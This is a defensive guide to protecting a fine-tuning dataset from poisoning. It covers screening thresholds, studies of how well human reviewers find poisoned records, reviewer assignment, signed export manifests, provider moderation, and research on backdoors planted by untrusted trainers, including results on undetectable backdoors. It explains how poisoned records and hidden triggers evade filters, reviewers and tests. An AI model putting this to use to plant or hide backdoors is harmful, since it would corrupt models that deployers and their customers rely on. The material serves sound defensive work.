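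Screening is still worthwhile. If the company set aside everything the program flagged and drew its 5,000 records at random from the rest, it should expect to export about 11 poisoned records instead of 25. People would still need to read the records that pass.

### Setting the thresholds

Most of these checks produce a score, and the company has to decide how high a score should trigger a flag. The usual method is to score a set of records known to be clean and choose a cut-off that few of them exceed. In one of its tests, *Cordyceps* (2026) used 500 clean records and set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of their scores for a false positive rate of 5%, and at the 90th for 10%.

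A cut-off set from 500 records is only approximate. The true false positive rate could easily be from 3% to 7%, so the example company could flag between 600 and 1,400 clean records. The method also doesn't measure the catch rate, which the company can estimate only by planting test records.

The clean records have to resemble the ones the company will screen. Draganov and colleagues set their word-frequency check to flag 5% of one public dataset, and it flagged 3.6% of a different one. The check could flag far too many records if the company set its cut-offs on its experts' tidy prose and then applied them to customers' chats, which contain typing errors and slang. The company should set a separate cut-off for each source, using a few hundred records from that source that people have read carefully. If the readers missed two or three poisoned records, the 95th percentile would hardly move.

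Cut-offs don't transfer well between models either. The best cut-off for the gradient score was around 0.70 for two of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested and often about 0.80 for two others. Their program therefore looks for two humps in the distribution of scores, one for clean records and one for poisoned ones, and puts the cut-off in the dip between them. If it can't find two humps, it uses 0.7. With only 0.5% of records poisoned, the second hump might be too small to find.

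*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the cut-off to the data, by ranking examples in several ways and checking where the rankings agree. Across 19 attacks on models that handle images and text, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It relies on comparing images with their captions, so a company that works only with text can't use it directly. It also removed clean examples from datasets with no poison, and it failed against some attackers who knew how it worked.

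Running several checks makes false positives accumulate. If the company ran five checks that each flagged 5% of clean records, and their mistakes were independent, about 23% of the clean records, or 4,500, would be flagged at least once. Requiring two checks to agree would cut this to about 450. But a trigger word may show up only in the word-frequency check, so requiring agreement would let the poison through. A sensible compromise is to act on a single flag from a precise check, such as the link rule, and to require agreement among the less precise ones.

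### What to do with flagged records

The company should automatically withdraw only records with clear faults, such as a forbidden link, and quarantine the other flagged records, because about 94% of flags may be wrong.

Reading all 1,055 flagged records would take about 18 hours at a minute each. The company would still have plenty of candidates if it dropped them all unread, but the clean records that a program flags are often unusual cases, such as a complaint in broken English or a question about a rare product. Without those examples, its assistant would be worse at helping such customers. The company would also learn nothing about who was attacking it.

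Counting flags by contributor is a better start. A contractor who wrote 500 clean records should get about 25 false flags, and random variation would rarely take the number above 35. If the contractor had poisoned 100 of the 500, the program would flag 60 of those and about 20 of the other 400, or 80 in total. A single flag is weak evidence, but 80 are hard to attribute to chance. An honest contractor with an odd writing style could also collect many flags, so somebody should read the records before accusing anyone.

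This doesn't work for customers, who each have only two or three records. The company can instead group their flags by topic, product or shared phrase. It should also have someone read a random sample of perhaps 200 flagged chats.

One confirmed poisoned record is very useful because it gives the company the description of the attack that its reviewing model lacked. The company should quarantine everything from the same contributor and search all 20,000 records for the same phrases and recommendations. It should then rerun the language-model review with the new description, including on records already approved or exported.

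Contributors should not learn which check stopped a record. An honest contractor needs to know that an answer was wrong, and a reviewer can explain that. A score or a filter's name would mainly help someone trying to get past the filter.

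## Human review and approval

Screening that catches 60% of poisoned records leaves 40 of the example company's 100 for human readers to find. An attacker who writes attractive records could get all 40 chosen for the export, so it is safest to assume that the export contains all of them.

One record in 125 would then be poisoned. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each record would see a poisoned one about every four hours.

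### What one record can show

A reader who knows the subject can spot a false fact, unsafe advice or an answer to the wrong question in a single record. For example, an employee who checks the returns policy can see that an answer giving 14 days is wrong. But the employee can't detect a slant towards one courier from a single record, because an answer that recommends a courier is normal.

| Sign of trouble | Does it show in one record? | What the reader needs |
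|---|---|---|
| False fact or wrong answer | Yes | The current policy |
| Unsafe advice | Yes | Knowledge of the product |
| Odd phrase or symbol | Sometimes | A count of how often it appears elsewhere |
| Repeated cue | No | Similar records side by side, and a text search |
| Slant towards one courier | No | Every record on the topic, and the normal rate |
| One author's habit | No | Everything that author wrote |

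Reviewers may be unable to see some poison at any scale. Draganov and colleagues publish a few of the records that made models respond more favorably to the United Kingdom. One record is a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the short, correct answer "59°". The researchers thought the samples looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could detect the poison.

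### How well people find poisoned records

Nobody seems to have tested reviewers on poisoned chat records like this company's. The closest evidence comes from a few small studies in which people looked for poisoned training examples, mostly computer code.

For *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three software engineers each read three samples of 375 records, about 5% of them poisoned. In one sample the trigger was always the same snippet of code, and the engineers found every poisoned record. One of them noticed that an error-handling statement had appeared before, then used the editor's search to find the rest. When the trigger varied from record to record, they found 89% of the poisoned records.

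In the third sample, the attacker had spread the trigger over several places in each program, and the engineers found only 4% of the poisoned records. About 97% of the records they flagged were clean. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but the figure makes sense only as the share of flags that were wrong. One engineer admitted to marking whatever code looked messy. The engineers spent an average of 126 minutes on this sample and 44 on the easy one, so they did not fail because they rushed.

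*SABER* (2024) reports a similar range of detection rates. Three graduate students caught all the records poisoned by one older attack and 86% of those poisoned by another, but only 3% of those poisoned by the paper's own method, which puts asterisks around an ordinary word such as "maximum". People often use asterisks for emphasis, so the marks hardly look suspicious.

The largest of these studies is *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), in which 20 people each judged 450 pieces of code. The researchers primed ten with knowledge of backdoors in language models and ten with knowledge of backdoors in image models, then took a majority vote in each group. When the trigger was a piece of useless code, the language-model group caught 100% of the poison and the image-model group caught 92%. When it was an unusual coding style, they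 caught 50% and 42%. The language-model group did better on every type of trigger, so it is probably worth showing reviewers examples of poisoned text before they start.

In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) hid one poisoned sentence among 99 clean ones and gave six doctoral students unlimited time to look for it. Two of them found it. The sentence was "The micromanagement from Alberta creates endless conflict", which doesn't contain the attack's trigger, the name James Bond. The attack pairs a sentence with a label that contradicts it, such as a complaint labelled as positive. The students had no labels, so they couldn't see the contradiction. A company's reviewers should therefore always judge the prompt and the answer together. Xue and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions from such a small test, since two out of six is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about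 4% to 78%.

The company's readers would probably do worse than these participants, who knew they were looking for poison and mostly had much more of it to find. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People also miss more as they tire. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watching a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the hand missed more of them after the first half hour.

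Ordinary errors can also survive for years in data that many people use. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited ten popular machine learning test sets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

The 70% human catch rate assumed for the example company is therefore plausible for poison with a repeated cue or a visible error, but it is far too high for poison as hard to spot as the worst cases in these studies.

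### Trusting a plausible answer

People readily accept fluent answers from a machine. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Those who used a poisoned coding assistant accepted its insecure code in 70% to 90% of cases.

Warnings don't always stop developers from accepting insecure code. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, studied 76 freelance developers who had to write code for storing passwords. Most of them had an assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5, an insecure method. Of those who received a warning about insecure suggestions, 32% still accepted a weak solution, often with confidence.

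Both groups of developers were trying to finish a job. Reviewers would probably accept less, because their job is to find fault. Researchers also disagree about whether AI help makes people's code less secure in general. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that it did, and that people with an assistant were more likely to believe their code was secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, studied 159 developers and found no significant difference in security between those who used Google's Gemini and those who didn't. Programming experience did improve security in their study, which is a reason for the example company to have people who handle deliveries read the answers about delivery.

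Automated review comments also affect where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted faults. In some reviews, the developers started from comments written by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of its findings and mostly looked at the code it had flagged. They found more minor problems than in unaided reviews, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time.

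The company's readers could make a similar mistake, because they know a program has already passed every record they review. They should judge each record before they see any screening scores. An investigator of quarantined records does need the scores, since the flag is the reason for the investigation.

### Designing the reading task

Readers can answer a question such as "Is this record safe?" with a quick yes. A written checklist works better if another person could verify each answer:

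- Which page of the current policy supports each fact?
- What would happen to a customer who followed this advice exactly?
- Does the answer mention a company, product or link that the customer didn't ask about?
- Does the prompt contain a word, symbol or instruction that a real customer would have no reason to include?
- Does the answer fit this particular prompt?

There is some evidence that specific instructions help. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that explicit security instructions steered developers who used AI assistants towards secure results.

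The order of the records also matters, because the engineers who caught everything noticed a repetition. If the company shuffled its 5,000 records, a reader would see fewer than one of the 40 poisoned records in every 100, on average, and would have nothing to compare it with. If all 40 came from one contractor who had written 250 records, grouping by author would raise the rate to 16 in every 100 for whoever read that contractor's work. If all 40 were among 300 records about delivery, grouping by topic would raise it to about 13 in every 100 for the reader of that group.

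If there are two readers, one can read the records grouped by author and the other can read them grouped by topic. Grouping by author helps little with customer chats, so both people should read those by topic, or one of them by shared phrases. Readers also need a search box that covers every candidate record, so they can immediately check whether an odd phrase appears elsewhere.

The two readers should not see each other's verdicts until both have finished. Jost and colleagues marked their participants' code this way. Two researchers assessed every submission separately, then discussed their disagreements.

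In the company's process, either reader should be able to stop a record. If each reader catches 70% of poisoned records and their mistakes are independent, this rule stops 91%, while requiring both readers to object stops only 49%. Letting either reader stop a record also excludes more good records, but the company has plenty to spare.

A reader who finds something wrong should quarantine the record without editing the text. *CyberDual* (2026), a study of AI models that review code, found that in 79% of the attacks GPT-6-Sol failed to stop, the model had rejected the change but edited the code in the wrong place. A person could make the same mistake by correcting a contractor's spelling and leaving the trigger in.

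The reader's screen should show the text's provenance, including its source, author, earlier edits and any model that drafted it. Provenance can make a harmless-looking detail suspicious, for instance when a contractor hired to write about returns keeps mentioning couriers. But a label such as "own experts" could also make a reader less careful. There is little evidence on this. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they reviewed code with and without labels saying a language model had written it, but it did not measure how many of the planted faults they found. As a precaution, the screen could show the provenance only after the reader has answered the checklist, and then let the reader change a pass to a doubt.

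### What a sample can do

With the checklist, two minutes per reading is more realistic than one. Reading 5,000 records twice would then take about 333 hours and cost about $13,300 at $40 an hour.

Reading a random 5% of the export is much cheaper. That is 250 records, which one person can read in a little over eight hours. The sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40 poisoned records, but the reader also has to recognise it. If s is the share of records in the sample, r is the chance that a reader recognises a poisoned record, and m is the number of poisoned records, the chance of an alarm is about

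P = 1 − (1 − s·r)^m

If a reader checks a random 5% of the records and recognizes 70% of the poisoned ones they see, they have a 76% chance of catching at least one of 40 poisoned records. On average, though, they would remove only 1.4 of the 40, so checking a sample can reveal that the set is poisoned but can't clean it.

The alarm is also unreliable against a skilled attacker. If readers recognised only 4% of the poisoned records, as in the hardest sample of *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, the chance of an alarm would fall to about 8%. Even if readers recognised every poisoned record, finding none in a sample of 250 would be weak evidence that the data is clean. At the usual 95% confidence level, the 5,000 records could still contain almost 60 poisoned ones, more than many backdoors need.

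Sampling therefore makes sense as an extra check on records that people have already read. A confirmed poisoned record found by sampling should trigger the same quarantine and search as one found by screening.

### Full reading and overlapping mistakes

If one person reads all 5,000 records and catches 70% of the 40 poisoned ones, 12 get through. That calculation assumes the poisoned records that got past the screening program are no harder for people to spot than the ones it stopped.

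Poisoned records that pass screening may well be harder for a human reader to catch. Suppose screening stops 60 of 100 poisoned records, and a reader shown all 100 would catch 70, including those 60. The reader would then catch only 10 of the 40 that passed screening, and 30 would get through. The catch rate would fall from 70% to 25%, even though the reader is as good as before.

| Overlap in mistakes | Poisoned records left after one reading | Left after two readings |
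|---|---|---|
| None: program and readers err independently | 12 | 3.6 |
| Both readers miss the same records, but independently of the program | 12 | 12 |
| Program and readers overlap as far as possible | 30 | 30 |
| Hours of reading | 167 | 333 |

In the worst case, the second reading takes another 167 hours and removes nothing. The 30 records left would be enough to create some of the backdoors in published experiments.

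The errors of human reviewers and screening programs are probably correlated but not identical. Furukawa and Oprea say most of their filters failed because the poisoned records read like ordinary, on-topic examples with nothing harmful in them. Such records would probably fool a person too. But people have information that a screening program lacks, such as last week's change to the returns policy, so the overlap should be smaller for records that state false facts.

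A second reader may repeat the first one's mistakes on some attacks but not on others. For one kind of planted attack in *CyberDual*, the three AI reviewers missed mostly different cases, so a second reviewer helped even when it came from the same company as the first. For another kind, the reviewers from Anthropic's Claude family tended to miss the same cases. These figures don't carry over to people, but two employees with the same training and the same checklist could plausibly miss similar cases too. That is another reason to give the two readers different groupings and to choose them from different departments.

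Two independent readers also allow a rough estimate of what both of them missed. If one finds a poisoned records, the other finds b, and c of these are the same records, then the total is roughly

N ≈ ab / c

If two readers each find 28 poisoned records and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 28 × 28 / 20, or about 39. Together they have found 36, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that every poisoned record is equally easy to notice. Records that neither reader could recognise don't affect the readers' counts or the overlap, so the true number left could be much higher.

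### When full reading is affordable

Reading time rises in proportion to the number of records, so the company should ask whether it needs 5,000. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA, a model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and it gave good answers to a wide range of requests. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 worked problems to make a model with 32 billion weights much better at competition mathematics. OpenAI and Google also advise starting with a small dataset.

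These projects mainly taught a capable base model a style of answering or a way of reasoning. A support assistant may need more examples to cover rare products and unusual complaints, although it can retrieve many of the facts.

Having two people each read 1,000 records would take 67 hours in total. A third reading would bring this to 100 hours, still less than a third of the time needed to read 5,000 twice. The company could also fill an export this small with the 1,000 candidates its own experts wrote, so it would not have to trust customers, contractors or the public dataset. The assistant would then learn nothing from real customers' spelling and slang, and a dishonest expert would have more influence.

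If the company still used outside sources, a smaller set would help only if it didn't contain a higher share of poisoned records. A random 1,000 of the 5,000 records would contain about eight of the 40 poisoned ones, and two independent readings would leave fewer than one. If all 40 were chosen for their attractive style, they would make up 4% of the training data. The trainer might also make more passes over a small set, which strengthens the effect of each poisoned record.

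A sensible approach is to start with 1,000 fully read records, test the tuned model, and add more only where it does badly. Reading each further 1,000 records twice would take another 67 hours. If the model did badly only on questions about damaged goods, a few hundred extra records on that subject might be enough.

### Careless and compromised approvers

The log can help identify readers who have stopped reading. Somebody who passes 300 records in an hour averages 12 seconds on each and can't have checked the policy every time. Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, since the engineers who caught every copy of the fixed trigger averaged seven seconds a record. A manager should also look at the written reasons, because a careless reader tends to paste the same one into every record.

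Shorter shifts should reduce honest lapses. If nobody reads for more than four hours a day, 333 hours of reading takes one person about 83 working days, or a team of six about 14. The company can also mix in a few records it knows are bad. Reviewers then find bad records more often, which should keep them more alert, and the company can see who isn't paying attention. The export program must exclude these planted records.

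A compromised approver is more dangerous than a careless one, because they can pass the records that the attacker wants. The rule against approving one's own records doesn't prevent this if an accomplice wrote the poisoned ones. If approvers could choose what to read, one corrupt approver could pick all 40 poisoned records. Only one honest approver would then read each record, and about 12 would get through.

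The company should therefore assign records at random. With six readers and two readings per record, a corrupt reader would receive about 13 of the 40 poisoned records. The other 27 would get two honest readings, and about six of the 40 would get through in total. Two conspirators who could choose their own work could approve all 40, but under random assignment they would share only one record in 15, or about three of the 40. The company can still keep records grouped by author or topic if it assigns whole batches at random, although a corrupt reader might then receive a batch that contains most of the poison.

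Someone who steals an approver's password can do as much harm as a corrupt approver. Pan recommends signing each batch of training data with a key that the security team controls, so that stolen storage credentials aren't enough to poison a model. The company could require a similar signature for every approval, made with a physical security key that the approver has to touch.

If the company discovers that an approver was compromised, it should send every record that person approved back to the screened tier. If 10,000 readings were split evenly among six people, about 1,670 records would need rereading, which would take about 56 hours. The replacement readers should not see the old verdicts or the reasons for them.

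## Exporting approved records to an outside trainer

The readers' work is wasted if the file that reaches the trainer differs from the text they approved. Suppose the example company's readers have approved 5,000 records. A few of those may still be poisoned, and the export procedure can't fix them; it can only ensure that the trainer receives nothing the readers didn't approve.

### The procedure

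1. Freeze the approved set. The export program copies the record store and the approval log at a fixed time, and nobody can write to the copies. Otherwise somebody could edit a record after the program had checked it but before the program wrote it to the file.
2. Select the records. The program takes only those in the approved tier whose text matches the content hash in the approval log.
3. Check the finished file. A second program reads it, recomputes every record's hash and compares each one with the log again. This catches mistakes in converting the records to the trainer's format, as well as tampering.
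4. Write and sign a manifest, which lists the hash of every record in the export.
5. Have a second person release the export. They check the manifest, the number of records from each source and the account that will receive the file.
6. Send the file and the manifest over an authenticated channel, meaning a connection on which both sides prove who they are.
7. Wait for confirmation. The trainer computes the hash of the file it received and sends it back. Training starts only if this hash matches the one in the manifest.

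OWASP recommends several parts of this procedure, such as hashing the entries of a dataset. For material that shapes an AI agent's behaviour, it also advises assigning the roles of author, reviewer and deployer to different people. The fifth step applies the same idea to exports. If one person could both prepare and release an export, a thief with that person's password could send 12,000 customer chats to any account.

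### The selection rule

In pseudocode, the second step looks like this:

```
for each record in frozen_store:
    approval = frozen_log.latest_approval(record.id)

    if record.tier is not "approved":              skip
    if approval is missing:                        skip
    if record.project is not "support assistant":  skip
    if record.id is in planted_tests:              skip

    if hash(record.text) differs from approval.text_hash
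    or hash(record.source, record.author) differs from approval.origin_hash:
        return record to raw
        hold the release and alert an investigator
        skip

    add record to export
```

These conditions implement exclusion by default. The list of planted tests keeps out the bad records that were added to check readers' attention, in case a reader approved one by mistake.

Here "record.text" also includes less obvious fields, such as the weather tool definition in OpenAI's sample records. An export program that added a standard system instruction to every record would put unapproved text into all 5,000, so the company should add any such instruction before review.

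The program should compute each record's hash from its fields in a fixed order, so that the hash stays the same whichever format the trainer wants. The hash of the whole file covers its exact bytes, and the trainer can compute it without knowing anything about the company's record store.

### A record edited after approval

For example, on November 18 two readers approve the answer about returning a kettle, and the approval log records its hash, 7c1e…a93f. On the night of December 2, somebody using an employee's login changes "30 days" to "14 days" directly in the database, which bypasses the store's own check for edits. The record's tier is still "approved", and the log still shows two genuine approvals.

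The next morning the export program computes the hash of the edited text and gets 52b0…e41d. (Both hashes are invented.) The hashes don't match, so the program returns the record to raw and holds the release. Checking the file's size would have missed the change, because "30" and "14" are the same length.

The other 4,999 records match their hashes, but the company shouldn't release them until an investigator finds out whose login it was and whether the same person could also write to the approval log. Someone with that access could have replaced some texts and their hashes together, so a match wouldn't show that the text is still what the readers approved. If the log is sound, the company can release the 4,999 records and send the kettle record back through the gates.

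### The manifest

The manifest for that export could look like this, again with invented values:

```
export:          support-2026-12-03
project:         support assistant
records:         4,999
file hash:       b84d…20c7
base model:      [name and exact version]
passes:          3
learning rate:   [value agreed with the trainer]
log frozen at:   2026-12-03 09:00 UTC
prepared by:     employee 22
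released by:     employee 09
record hashes:
     1           19fa…c302
     2           e07b…55d1
     ...
  4999           3d6c…81be
signature:       [made with the release key]
```

The company signs the manifest because a hash alone would not stop an attacker who could replace both the file and the manifest. It signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. The trainer should get the public key in advance through a separate channel, because an attacker who controlled the only channel could send a false key with a false manifest.

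The manifest includes the training settings because more passes or a higher learning rate strengthen the effect of any poison that got through. If the company accepts the default number of passes, it should record the number the trainer actually used, not just "default". Google Cloud's service adjusts the default to the size of the dataset, according to *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, so the word could mean different numbers for two exports.

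### Which services are open

Many companies would once have chosen OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but it will stop accepting jobs in early January. OpenAI already turns away new customers, and since July 2, 2026 it has also turned away organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing tuned models work only until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

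Every frozen export and its manifest are worth keeping, because a company that loses its tuned model can then train another on the same records. It won't have to pay for 333 hours of reading again, provided the approvals are still up to date.

Google still documents tuning for Gemini models, and its sample code uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Microsoft has kept older OpenAI models available for tuning on its own platform, and it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, according to a company blog post by davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Microsoft's *fine tuning overview* recommends GPT-4.1 to people just getting started, which suggests newcomers can still use the service. Amazon's documentation describes tuning on Bedrock, its platform for AI models.

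### What the services check and report

Some providers screen the data before training. A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quotes a failure message that named violence and also gave sample line numbers. Ayala's organisation needed those records to train a classifier, so the check was wrong for its purposes.

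Providers also test the finished model. Microsoft simulates conversations with it and blocks deployment if it produces harmful content too often. OpenAI scores it in 13 categories, such as harassment, propaganda and advice on committing crimes. Each has its own threshold, and customers can see which categories their model failed.

A provider's rejections can be hard to predict. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI refused a dataset as unsafe after the company's public moderation tool had flagged almost nothing in it. The customer could only guess whether the internal check was stricter or added up small risks across the file.

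Whether the provider confirms what it received matters more for the export procedure. OpenAI's sample response to an upload gives the file's name, size in bytes and ID, but no hash. When a job finishes, OpenAI also reports the number of passes, the learning rate multiplier, a random seed and the number of tokens used in training. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists fields for the number of examples, the number of training steps and some sample messages, but none for a hash of the data.

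The company can use these numbers for a rough check. If its 4,999 records average 300 tokens and the trainer makes three passes, the job should process about 4.5 million tokens. A reported total of 5.5 million would need explaining. But the company probably couldn't detect 50 extra records from the total, since they would add only 1%, and it couldn't detect an edit that left the token count unchanged.

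The services may also leave records out. Google drops examples that are too long or contain invalid images, then reports how many it dropped and gives reasons for a sample of them. The manifest would then list records that the model never saw. That is usually harmless, but if the assistant later handles long complaints badly, the company will want to know that long examples were dropped.

If a service reads its data from storage that the customer controls, the company can do part of the confirming itself. Google's service, for example, takes the location of a file in a storage bucket that the customer chooses. Anyone who can overwrite that file between its release and the start of the job can change what the model learns. The company should therefore lock the file when it is released and compute its hash again after training. For services that take direct uploads, it can download and hash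 the stored copy if the provider allows it.

### Why a provider's moderation can't replace vetting

Providers and their customers worry about different attackers. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker access: to the training data, to the model's weights, to the distribution of adapters (small add-on sets of trained weights), and to a provider's tuning interface alone. Moderation mainly targets the last kind, where a customer uploads data to make the provider's model dangerous. The example company worries about its contractors and customers, who have access to its training data.

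None of the 13 categories OpenAI checks for covers a support assistant that gives customers 14 days to return an item instead of 30, or one that keeps recommending the same courier. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation disabled models trained on harmful answers but let through a GPT-4o model with a planted political bias. A provider couldn't easily add a category for the support assistant's behavior, because it doesn't have the returns policy and doesn't know who wrote each record.

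A provider that tests without the trigger will miss a backdoor, even when the planted behaviour falls into a forbidden category. Checking the data first may not help, because an attacker's dataset can look entirely innocent (*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, 2025).

OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations, and AWS's *abuse detection* makes customers responsible for the content they upload.

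If a provider rejects a file because its check flags three records that two readers approved, somebody should quarantine those records and find out what the readers missed. The company should withdraw the records in the store and run the export procedure again from the beginning. Microsoft's error message more or less suggests deleting the three lines and uploading the file again, but the new file would no longer match the signed manifest, and staff would get used to editing exports by hand.

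### What a vetted export covers

| Threat | Does the vetted export protect against it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records from customers, contractors or a public dataset | Yes, as far as the gates catch them | Better screening and reading |
| A record edited after approval | Yes, if the approval log is intact | Keeping the log where editors can't write to it |
| A file altered on its way to the trainer | Yes, if the trainer confirms the hash | Locking the file in storage |
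| Records that the trainer adds, changes or leaves out | No | An audit of the training, or training in-house |
| A backdoor already in the base model | No | A base model from a trusted source, and tests |
| Altered training code, settings or random numbers | No | An audit of the training, or training in-house |
| Weights that the trainer edits after training | No | Training in-house |
| A model swapped on its way back | No | A signed hash of the finished weights |

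A reply with the correct hash shows that the trainer had the right file, but the trainer could still train on a different one. Checking which data the trainer used requires other methods, which examine the returned model.

For the last row, OWASP recommends recording a checksum of the approved weights after training and comparing it before deployment and at every update. This works only if the company receives the weights. If the model is hosted, the company gets only a model name to use in requests and has to trust that the name keeps referring to the same model.

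### BadNets and the untrusted trainer

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to set out what a dishonest trainer could do. In their scenario, a user sends a network design and training data to a trainer, who returns the weights Θ′. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer and keeps back some validation data. The user accepts the model only if

A(Θ′) ≥ a*

where A is the accuracy on the validation data and a* is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The trainer wants to pass this test and also to have the model give wrong outputs whenever an input has a secret property, the trigger. The two aims don't conflict, because the user's validation data almost never contains the trigger.

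Gu and colleagues gave the trainer complete freedom to add poisoned examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the weights by hand, though they mostly used poisoned examples. In one experiment, they trained a detector for American traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The detector's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so a user who checked only accuracy would have accepted it.

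In another experiment, a user took a detector of American traffic signs that someone else had backdoored and retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean data. The new model's accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture. The backdoor would have survived even if the user's data had passed every gate in an approval process.

*BadNets* dealt with image classifiers that were small by today's standards, but its trainer faced a constraint that the provider of a hosted model does not. The user chose the network's design and received the weights, so the trainer had to fit the backdoor into that design. A company that rents a hosted model sees neither the design nor the weights, so a dishonest provider could leave the model unchanged and run a separate program that watches for the trigger and replaces the answer.

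### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*BadNets* left open whether a more careful user could find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no user can, however careful. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

The first result uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects the manifest. The trainer adds a small routine to a classifier. The routine treats one part of each input as a signature on the rest, and changes the output if the signature is valid. The trainer holds the private key, so they can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want. Nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.

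This works for any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography depends on. Someone who could inspect the model might notice the routine, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. But customers of a hosted model can only test it from the outside, which the theorem shows isn't enough to detect the routine.

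The second result holds even if the user sees all the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower kind of model, a network with one hidden layer trained by a method called random Fourier features. For an input x, its output is

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution at the start. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding a secret key to x shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of every cosine and therefore of the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

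Telling the doctored numbers from honest ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe those problems are infeasible to solve and are building the next generation of encryption on them. If they are wrong, the proof no longer holds.

The trainer in the second result uses the agreed data and algorithm, and cheats only with the random numbers. An audit of the training computation, like the one Jin and colleagues propose, would therefore have to cover the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. The seed in OpenAI's job report doesn't solve this, because a customer can't check that the trainer used it.

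Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that training the returned model a little more on clean data can fail to remove a hidden backdoor. Any neural network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. Their signature backdoor can be made to survive in this way, but they leave open whether the backdoor hidden in random numbers can.

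Both results are about classifiers, and neither proves that a tuned language model can contain a perfectly hidden backdoor. The stronger result applies to networks in which training does not change the first layer, whereas training a language model usually changes weights throughout the network. Goldwasser and colleagues call the stronger result a proof of concept, but it does rule out any general promise that enough testing will expose a dishonest trainer.

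Attackers who can only plant records are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that they can't protect a backdoor with a secret key if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the poisoned records' answers. A training run that installs the rule has learned it from labelled examples. A defender with equally many examples, marked as triggering or not, can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

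Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance level when it was a proper cryptographic key.

Kaneko's theorem helps only after the company has found some of the poison, because it concerns working out the trigger from known examples. It also assumes that the defender can inspect the model. Still, a company that caught an attacker's 50 records could probably use them to recognise triggers that those records didn't contain. It would have no such assurance against a dishonest trainer, who can also choose the random numbers or write a key straight into the weights.

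### Contracts and access limits

Since the company can't detect everything a trainer might do, it has to limit what the trainer is allowed and able to do. A contract for the example company should require the trainer to:

- train only on a file whose hash matches the signed manifest
- start from the named version of the base model
- report the settings, random seed and any records it left out
- add no records without written consent
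- send a signed hash of the finished weights, if the company receives them
- report any security breach that could have affected the data or the model
- hold its subcontractors to the same terms

The fourth term matters even with an honest trainer. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* lists adding safety examples and removing problematic data among proposed defences. An honest trainer might do either, and the company would then have a model trained on a set of records that its own readers never saw.

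Contracts don't prevent misconduct, and a term does little if the company can't tell when the trainer breaks it. A small customer of a large cloud provider probably can't negotiate and has to choose between published terms, some of which are helpful. In *Encryption of custom models*, AWS promises to use tuning data only for that customer's tuning and not to store it after the job. This protects the customers whose chats are in the data, but it leaves only the company's own copy for any later investigation. AWS also warns that a tuned model can repeat parts of its training data, so the company has to remove confidential details before the export.

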